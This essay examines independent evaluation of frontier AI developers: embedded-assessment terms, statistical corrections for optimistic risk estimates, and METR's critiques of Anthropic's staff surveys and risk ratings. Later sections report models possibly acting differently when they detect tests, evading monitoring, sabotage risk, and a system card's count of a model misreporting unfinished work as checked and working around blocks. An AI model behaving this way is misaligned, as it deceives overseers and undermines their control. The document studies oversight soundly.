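AI developers have begun to host embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The developers choose who examines them, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions to limit the harm this can do. Under these conditions, developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should also be safe from retaliation, and their funding should continue even if their findings are unflattering.

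On the day the letter came out, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that its first embedded partner, the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. The two firms also have a joint business group, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* dates to a partnership in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee by displeasing Anthropic. Its findings may still be right, but the letter's conditions would rule out this kind of relationship.

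Turning down fees removes only part of an evaluator's stake. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but it uses their unreleased models and free computing power. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator whose research depends on access may worry about losing it, much like the infrastructure analysts who wanted to be hired for the next project.

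Charnock and colleagues also warn that developers who can choose when to be assessed may commission assessments mainly when they expect good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits are harder to prepare for, and inspectors of food, medicines and nuclear material already make them. Charnock and colleagues prefer to keep evaluators on site continuously, as at American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors. Because on-site evaluators may grow too close to their hosts, the paper suggests that evaluators who work elsewhere periodically review their findings.

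The letter's signatories ask for several evaluators with different expertise, but they don't ask that someone other than the developer choose the evaluators or that a second team repeat the tests. The changes in Gujarat included both. Some signatories run organisations that would do the evaluating, so they have a stake in how much evaluation developers buy and on what terms.

### What evaluators can see

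An honest evaluator can still miss a failure if the company controls what she sees. In July and August 2026, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had six days on site, instead of the two originally planned, and could not question the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

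Time limits can be just as restrictive in ordinary testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a new model before its release. It disclosed that it got four, according to NPR. The evaluators' own standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Finding no problem in a fifth of that time is less informative, even if every test SecureBio ran was good.

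Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes six people with company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

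OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what access it lacked.

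Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who has noticed a fault that her managers prefer to ignore is unlikely to come forward on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

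Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. Its publisher is suing OpenAI, so it has a stake too, but most of the terms it objects to appear in the companies' own announcements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but he also thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. He regards Goodfire's part as closer to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

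Even limited access can be enough to refute a claim that a system has no weaknesses, because a single real one disproves it. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### What evaluators can publish, and who acts on it

A company that can block publication can select results just as the builder with 20 batches could. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. But Infobae reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. A reader who sees only favourable reports from that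 tier therefore can't conclude that there were no unfavourable ones.

Removing evidence can weaken a report without changing its conclusions. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study of the pace of progress kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In an earlier case, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing an openly released model. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but differences between drafts are one of the few ways to detect steering.

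The OpenAI pilots have stricter limits. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, and that developers publish a response to each set of recommendations.

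Developers rarely seem to respond in public to the risks that evaluations find. The Belfer Center's November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had documented no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that it attributed to the finding.

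That figure means that outsiders usually can't tell whether an evaluation changed anything. Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the warnings, because a developer that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would still count as not responding. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the study and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and he signed the Forum's letter, so the three are not wholly independent arguments for stronger oversight.

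Of the 211 adverse findings that the Belfer Center study could track, 40 had a documented influence on government policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could punish polluters, so the plants had reason to clean up once the readings were accurate.

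## Correcting an estimate for known optimism

A regulator who can't test a safeguard thousands of times may still know how wrong earlier estimates of the same kind were. If similar teams have usually underestimated their risks by a factor of five, the regulator can multiply a new team's estimate of 0.1% by five. British government departments already adjust cost estimates for roads and buildings in a similar way. This method requires a record of past errors, and a team that knows about the correction can get around it.

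### Treating a statement as data

Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, proposed that a decision-maker write down what she knows about an expert and then use Bayes' rule to update her own beliefs when she hears the expert's opinion. She treats the opinion as evidence, like a reading from an instrument that may be badly adjusted.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, give the example of a meteorologist who says there is a 2/3 chance of rain. If it has rained on only half the days when he said this, his forecasts are still useful, because a listener who knows his record can read his 2/3 as 1/2.

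For a single event, Bayes' rule says

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if the event will happen) / P(statement if it won't)

In another of their examples, an investigator initially puts the chance of rain at 50%. The investigator expects a forecaster's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to average 1 before a wet day and −1 before a dry one, with a variance of 1.25 in both cases. This forecaster is too timid, so the investigator should multiply the stated log-odds by 1.6, which makes the forecasts more extreme. A stated 67% becomes 75%, and a stated 82% becomes 92%.

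If every applicant writes 0.1% whether its safeguard is good or bad, the ratio is 1 and the regulator learns nothing.

### A factor of five

Suppose the regulator has a long record of estimates by similar teams and divides each failure rate that later emerged by the rate the team had stated. The median ratio is 5. The base-10 logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of the ratios are between 1.6 and 16. If the new team resembles the earlier ones, and the regulator knows nothing else about its safeguard, the stated 0.1% becomes

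median = 0.1% × 5 = 0.5%

90% range = 0.5% divided and multiplied by 10^(1.645 × 0.5), or about 0.08% to 3.3%

mean = 0.5% × exp((0.5 ln 10)²/2) ≈ 0.97%

The mean is nearly twice the median because ratios far above 5 raise it more than ratios far below 5 lower it. The mean is also the regulator's probability that the safeguard will fail next year. On this record, a regulator who hears 0.1% should put the probability at almost 1%, the figure the well-informed outsider gave.

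With only five past estimates, the regulator can't estimate the median ratio or the spread precisely. Even if the five have the same average and standard deviation as the long record, the 95% confidence interval for the median ratio runs from 1.2 to 21. The regulator can allow for this uncertainty by replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* illustrates the advantages of t-distributions when an analyst combines several people's opinions.

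| | Long record | Five past estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% range | 0.08% to 3.3% | 0.03% to 7.4% |
| Mean | 0.97% | About 2.5% |
| Chance that the true figure is 0.1% or lower | 8% | 14% |

The short record makes the team more likely to be right, but it also raises the mean. That mean is fragile because more than a quarter of it comes from ratios so large that the regulator has to cap the resulting failure probability at 100%.

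Working in odds avoids the cap. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes a common formula that multiplies the stated log-odds by one constant and adds another. Either adding ln 5 to the log-odds or multiplying them by 0.77 turns 0.1% into about 0.5%. But if a team claims 1 in 100,000, the first rule gives about 1 in 20,000 and the second about 1 in 7,000. The regulator can't determine which rule to use from a record made up of claims near 1 in 1,000. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, allow an expert's bias to vary with the true value, but they still need data in the range where the correction will be applied.

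### Correcting the range as well as the median

An expert can be overconfident as well as optimistic. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, correct the two errors separately. If an expert gives a 5% quantile L, a median R and a 95% quantile U, the corrected values are

R* = βR

L* = R* − a(R − L)

U* = R* + c(U − R)

The multiplier β moves the median, while a and c stretch the two sides of the range. The model estimates all three from the expert's past answers.

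Clemen and Lichtendahl tried this on the space-debris panel's estimates of the number of tracked objects entering orbit each year. One expert's 90% ranges missed 18 of the 26 true values, when he should have expected to miss two or three. The estimates of β, a and c were about 0.41, 2.1 and 7.7. For the following year he gave 572, 712 and 865, and the model changed these to 2, 335 and 1,490.

The correction lowered his median because his past medians had mostly been too high. The regulator can see the direction of the error in the record, so she doesn't have to assume that an expert with a stake is optimistic. But these are the seed questions that failed in the original study, so the multipliers partly measure how hard the questions were. They could badly distort the same expert's answers on a subject he knew well.

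A second version of the model treats each expert as a member of a population, so it can correct estimates from someone with no track record. When a new expert gives 400, 450 and 500, it returns 38, 417 and 1,202. A regulator would treat a new safeguard team the same way, but the correction works only if the team resembles the earlier ones.

### Official uplifts for project costs

The main practical precedent is reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar projects. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* calls this taking an "outside view".

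The UK Treasury hired the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald to measure errors in past estimates. The firm's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) started with 80 projects from the previous 20 years and found enough information on 50, each costing more than £40 million. It defined optimism bias as the percentage by which the actual figure exceeded the estimate. Conventionally procured projects cost an average of 47% more than estimated in their early business cases.

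| Project type | Average cost overrun | Upper uplift | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 214% | 200% | 10% |

The upper uplifts are therefore roughly the average past overruns, not worst cases. Mott MacDonald meant both columns as starting values and expected good risk management to reduce the bias. The samples were small, and the 214% was largely due to a single project. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) says public bodies should base the adjustment on their own past forecast errors and use generic figures only if they have no such record.

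Flyvbjerg (2004) wrote separate guidance for transport, with rail figures drawn from 46 projects, only three of them British. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, enlarged the rail sample to 355 projects and the whole database to about 7,000. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) compared the results with the uplifts then in use. For early estimates, road projects overran by an average of 48%, against an uplift of 44%, and rail projects by 56%, against 66%. IT projects overran by 69%, against an uplift of 200%, which the reviewers suspected may never have been accurate.

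It is less clear whether the uplifts have made budgets accurate. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail costs were on average only 7% above estimates that included uplifts and contingencies. But according to a post on an LSE blog, the costs of HS2, Britain's second high-speed railway, far exceeded even the adjusted upper bounds. Both can be true, because an uplift based on averages can suit most projects and still be far too small for the largest one.

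Oxford Global Projects also reviewed tests of the method elsewhere. In one, forecasts built from three-quarters of a set of 420 Turkish building projects beat conventional estimates on the remaining quarter. In another, of 56 construction projects, the method worked best when the comparison projects came from the same company. But a study in Saudi Arabia got better results from a model based on the causes of past overruns. Oxford Global Projects maintains the database and does this work for clients, so it has a stake in the method's reputation. De Reyck and colleagues asked it to test its new figures on projects it had not used to calculate them. They couldn't repeat the analysis themselves because the data were confidential.

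### What changes when failures are rare

An analyst can calculate a ratio for each finished road because its final cost is known, but most safeguards never fail during the period observed, so she has to pool them. If 200 safeguards each have a stated failure probability of 0.1% a year, she should expect one failure in five years if the estimates are correct. With the ratios in the example above, the expected number is 9.7, so she would conclude that the estimates were about ten times too low. This is higher than the median ratio of 5 because a count of failures reflects the mean. She also couldn't tell from the count whether every team's estimate was ten times too low or a few were a hundred times too low.

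The difference between the mean and the median matters for costs too. In the 2020 data, the median IT project met its budget at the final business case, but the average overrun was 42% because a few projects went far over budget. De Reyck and colleagues recommend using the mean, since a large enough portfolio of projects should then stay within its total budget. They also worry about dropping the highest and lowest 5% of results before averaging. For safeguards, the top 5% could include most of the danger. Savings on one road can also pay for overruns on another, but a year without accidents at one plant doesn't help the people hurt at another. HM Treasury warns that ranges and 90th percentiles often miss rare, extreme outcomes.

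### Assuming the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference needs no record of past estimates. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright set it out for safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only that she is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than y. Many distributions fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the highest chance of failure.

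Before any testing, the worst distribution puts probability 1 − x on a system that fails on each demand with probability y, and probability x on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + (1 − x)y.

The 2011 paper examines an informal way of reasoning in which someone who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 treats it as certain to be below 1 in 1,000. Without test evidence, the worst-case failure probability is about 1 in 100, because the 1% doubt contributes far more to it than the claimed 1 in 100,000 does.

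Tests reduce this quickly. If n independent trials produce no failures, the worst case is the largest value, over all q above y, of

[(1 − x)y(1 − y)^n + xq(1 − q)^n] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − q)^n]

Here q is the failure probability if the claim is false. A system that always fails would have failed the first trial, and one that is only slightly worse than claimed adds little risk, so the worst q is somewhere in between. In the 99% example, four trials without a failure are enough to bring the worst case below 1 in 1,000.

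The builders' limit of 0.1% a year is equivalent to 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If they are 90% confident in that limit and testers see no failures in 3,000 trials, the worst case is about 1.1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, the trials alone would support only about 1 in 1,000, so most of the reassurance comes from the builders' 90% confidence.

The team's 90% confidence can be optimistic too. Based on the long record of similar teams, there was only an 8% chance that the true figure was as low as the team said. Using 8% instead of 90% raises the worst case to about 5 in 10,000, or 0.5% a year. The method protects the regulator if the builders choose a distribution that suits them, but someone else should set the confidence.

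### When the team knows the correction

Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage's warning about adjusting the judgments of an expert who suspects you are doing so: "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition." A team that wants the regulator to believe 0.1%, and knows about the factor of five, can write 0.02%. If every team does this, the next update of the record will show a factor of 25, and the teams will write 0.004%. If a sincere team still writes 0.1%, the regulator will then take it to mean 2.5%.

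Cost uplifts have the same weakness because they multiply the sponsor's own estimate. The sponsor of a £100 million road who expects a 44% uplift could submit £69 million, which the uplift would raise to about £100 million. HM Treasury also tells practitioners to reduce the adjustment as they prevent specific risks. This is reasonable, but it lets an optimistic team argue that it has already fixed whatever went wrong on earlier projects, as the safeguard team certainly would.

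Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong answer to Savage, though they believe most experts would prefer to be well calibrated. That belief seems plausible for a sincere optimist, but not for a firm that needs an approval. The regulator could ignore the team's number and start from the failure rate of earlier safeguards, which the team cannot distort. But it would then lose what the team knows about its own design, unless the team can support that knowledge with test results.

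### An honest team with optimistic predecessors

A blanket correction is unfair to a team whose 0.1% estimate is right. It can also distort choices between projects. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected to large cost allowances for this reason, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017).

A team's own record can reduce the unfairness. In the factor-of-five example, suppose teams' usual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units, and each team's results vary around its usual ratio with a standard deviation of 0.4. Together these give the original 0.5. If a team has made one past estimate and it was exactly right, the correction falls from 5 to 2.8. After four past estimates that were right on average, it falls to 1.6. Few builders have a record that long, so a good new team's estimates will still be corrected mostly for its predecessors'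 optimism.

### Pooling people who share a bias

Asking more members of the same team doesn't solve the problem. If all ten members say 0.1%, their average is still five times too low. Multiplying it by five corrects the median but not the width of the range around it. An analyst who treated the ten answers as independent would get a 90% range of 0.27% to 0.91%. But if the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, because they read the same test reports and imagine the same faults, the range should be 0.09% to 2.8%, hardly narrower than for one person.

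Morris extended his theory in *Combining Expert Judgments*, where he proved that a decision-maker should multiply a calibrated expert's distribution by her own and rescale the result. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that this rule gives her no way to allow for dependence between her assessment and the expert's. For example, a regulator who formed her view by reading the builders' report would count the same evidence twice by using the rule.

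Two corrected estimates of 0.5% with independent errors would give a range of 0.13% to 1.9%. The regulator would therefore learn more from one outsider with separate evidence than from nine more members of the team.

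## How AI developers' own risk estimates are collected and checked

To correct an estimate for past optimism, a regulator needs to know how earlier estimates turned out. This is hard to establish for AI developers' estimates, because most concern catastrophes that have never happened, and many are expressed in words such as "very low" instead of probabilities. Outsiders therefore have to judge the estimates mainly by how the developer arrived at them, and Anthropic has described its procedure in enough detail for them to do so.

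Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk from the company's models. One is that AI could automate research and development, speeding up technical fields enough to upset the balance of power between nations or help AI systems with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low". It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and its main evidence that the model could not do such research was a survey of 16 of its own staff.

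### How Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic first tried to use tests to determine whether Opus 4.6 could do research. In one, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model achieved 427-fold with an experimental set-up and 190-fold with the standard one. It did so well on most of the tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was incapable of research. Anthropic called its case for ruling out this capability more tenuous than for any previous model, and relied mainly on the survey.

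Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

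Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. Several of them had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported in its summary that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement.

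Anthropic had not set in advance how many yes answers would put a model over the threshold, although it expected such a model to get many from most parts of the company. Different readers could therefore take five yes answers out of 16 as a warning or as noise. An internal team criticised the draft assessment, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the decision.

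Employees of an AI developer have a stake in such a decision, which could bias them either way. They might say "no" because that makes it easier to release the model without further precautions. They might also say "yes" because it makes the company's product look impressive, or because they worry about AI and want stricter precautions.

Anthropic had also made the staff's answer matter less. Under its policy at the time, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It had already promised to write one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on a difficult and subjective judgment, so a "no" from the staff saved it little work. Other regulated firms could copy this. A safeguard team that must install a backup whatever failure rate it estimates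 has less reason to understate that rate. But Anthropic then used the same survey to support its "very low" rating, and it had no similar precaution for that use.

### METR's objections

METR, the organisation that ran the trial of AI coding tools, examined this part of the February report at Anthropic's invitation. It saw unpublished material, including the survey questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk.

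The lowest answer available on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 45% or at 0.1%. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage. Written percentages would also show who disagreed. If 15 people said 1% and one said 30%, the average would be only 2.8%, but an analyst would know whose reasons to ask for.

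The coarse options also made the answers impossible to score. Most risk estimates take decades to check, but this question had a three-month deadline. If no replacement appeared by then, someone who had said 2% would get a Brier penalty of 0.0004 and someone who had said 45% would get 0.20, but an answer of "below 50%" can't be scored this way. The outcome would still have been hard to interpret, because a replacement might not appear simply because nobody tried to build one. An early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was in use inside the company from 24 February, so employees had little reason to spend three months improving Opus 4.6.

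METR also objected that Anthropic had contacted only the five people whose answers implied a high risk. It thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It rated the issue minor.

Following up on only one kind of answer can bias a result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose that four of 16 employees believe in a replacement and 12 do not, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The first count is six yes answers, three of them mistaken. If the analyst talks only to those six, the count drops to three, because the analyst never talks to the believer who mistakenly said "no". Talking to everyone would give the correct count of four. Anthropic had a fair reason to question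 inconsistent yes answers, but it could also have looked for inconsistent no answers, such as a "no" from someone who said the model had multiplied her output several times. The system card gives the original counts of 11, three and two, so readers can see what the follow-up changed.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. In its original review, METR treated the miscount as a significant issue, but it dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

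The wording may have steered people as well. The survey's title referred to "ASL 4", the stricter level of safeguards at issue, and employees read in the first sentence that their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect them had to contradict the form. METR considered this problem minor too, and recommended neutral wording.

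With five yes answers out of 16, the share of all technical staff who would say "yes" could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. If the true count was zero, the 95% upper bound is 17%. Surveying 160 people would narrow these ranges, but it would only measure opinion inside Anthropic more precisely. It would not reveal whether the staff all had the same mistaken impression of the model.

METR's other significant objection to the survey was that people are poorly calibrated about how AI affects their work. It cited its own trial, in which developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That error would make employees overrate a model, so if Anthropic's staff shared it, their "no" should be more reassuring. However, METR also doubted whether people can judge how capable a model would become with better tools, especially a model they have barely used. The trial did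 not measure this, and people could easily underrate it.

### A model that replaces nobody

METR also found that a model might speed up research enormously without fully replacing anyone. Anthropic had reasoned that a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't automate research, and no survey could fill this gap in the argument. Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and 20% deciding what to study. A model that did the first part instantly would let them finish projects up to five times as fast, even though it couldn't do anyone's whole job. The gain would be smaller if the experiments had to wait for computers.

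Anthropic had also assumed that models would automate AI research before other fields, such as weapons research, so it treated AI research as an early warning for those fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing how models perform in different fields.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if the February report had been its only evidence. By late April, though, it also had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science.

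The absence of a public demonstration can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can automate some field. She also thinks that if it could, there is a 90% chance that someone would have shown it publicly by now, because many people had a reason to try and a success would have been hard to miss. If she has heard of no such demonstration, her estimate should fall from 10% to about 1%.

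But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the February rating but not the method that produced it. A company that uses the same method for its next model can't count on later evidence to support its rating.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its review. The two had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a general veto because they were still trying out the process. It neither used the veto nor removed anything. METR was free throughout to say that it was working on a review, so if it had then published nothing and given no reason, that would at least have looked suspicious. METR said it aimed to move towards reviews in which the developer can remove sensitive details but has no general veto.

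### Later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, about two weeks after METR sent Anthropic its list of objections. Anthropic had asked 18 people about the new model. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of improvements. Anthropic did not go back to the respondents this time. It suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

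The headline result rose from zero out of 16 to five out of 18, but the first answers hardly differ, at 31% and 28%. The follow-up calls therefore changed the reported result much more than the new model did. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6. The two groups may have included different kinds of people, or employees may expect more of a replacement as they get used to better models. Surveys this small would also usually miss even a rise from 31% to 60%.

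By then the survey had become less important. Under its revised policy, Anthropic assessed whether a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of it into one. This covers the acceleration that METR had said the February argument left out. The main reason Anthropic gave for its answer was that staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The officer responsible for the safety policy made that judgment after talking to employees and watching their work, and Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for it. METR could criticise the survey's questions and answer options because they were on record, but a reviewer has much less to examine when one executive forms an overall impression.

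In June 2026, Anthropic released a system card for Claude Mythos 5 that reports no staff survey about replacing researchers, so METR's advice about survey wording and answer options did not apply. Instead, the card gives examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not. In nine, it worked around a block instead of stopping.

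These examples let readers see what the staff saw. But Anthropic used Claude to find them, so they may leave out mistakes that Claude tends not to notice. They also aren't compared with the work of human researchers, who sometimes state guesses as facts too. A model could make such mistakes in 5% of its tasks and still speed up research a great deal.

Anthropic's other evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, each plus or minus about four points. Mythos Preview had already risen above the earlier trend, and Anthropic argued that if AI had begun to accelerate its own development, Mythos 5 should have risen further above it, which it did not. The check is sensible, but one model's score is weak evidence when the uncertainty is larger than the gap between the two models. Anthropic also cited internal measures of acceleration,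 most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons.

METR's test results helped preserve the rating of Opus 4.6. METR later tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic and said that a more confident answer would need more time and tests.

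### When developers judge their own safeguards

These surveys and tests all concern what a model can do, not whether a developer's safeguards would stop it from causing harm. When a developer answers that second question, it is judging its own work. Anthropic addresses the question in reports on "sabotage", which is when a model uses its access to a company's systems to tamper with them or with the company's decisions.

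In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Two Anthropic employees and an outside organisation, METR, reviewed the report. In its October review, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some reasoning in the report might be overconfident. Bowman and colleagues had argued that the models could not hide their reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that this did not cover simple reasoning, such as noticing that a situation is a test, so Anthropic might be too sure that its monitoring would catch bad behaviour.

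In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". But it worried that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

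A few weeks without warning signs are much weaker evidence about sabotage than about research ability. If a model could automate research, it would probably show this soon because people would be asking it to, but a model that might sabotage its developer could behave well for a long time before it had the opportunity. Those weeks are still evidence against frequent, serious misbehaviour, which may be all METR meant.

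In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its listed protections included classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. In August, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

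rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its rating for this category retroactively. The gap need not have led to any harm, and contractors are a different group from the public. Still, the February rating assumed a protection that was partly switched off at the time.

A small gap in a safeguard's coverage can matter more than its measured error rate. If a classifier misses one in 1,000 dangerous requests wherever it runs, and 2% of dangerous requests arrive through a channel where it doesn't run, about 2.1% of all dangerous requests will get through.

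METR did not review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, and a close reading might not have helped, since the mistake was in the facts rather than the reasoning. Sending a harmless test request through every channel to see whether the classifier reacted could have exposed the gap in a day. Seed questions could also have helped. For example, an analyst might have asked the people who run the classifiers what share of last month's traffic the classifiers had covered, then checked the logs. The answer to that question can be checked within an hour, unlike the answers to most questions about rare disasters.

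### Ratings before and after the summer of 2026

The table shows how Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' own misbehaviour over ten months.

| When | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
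| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low, unchanged from Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All models | Low |

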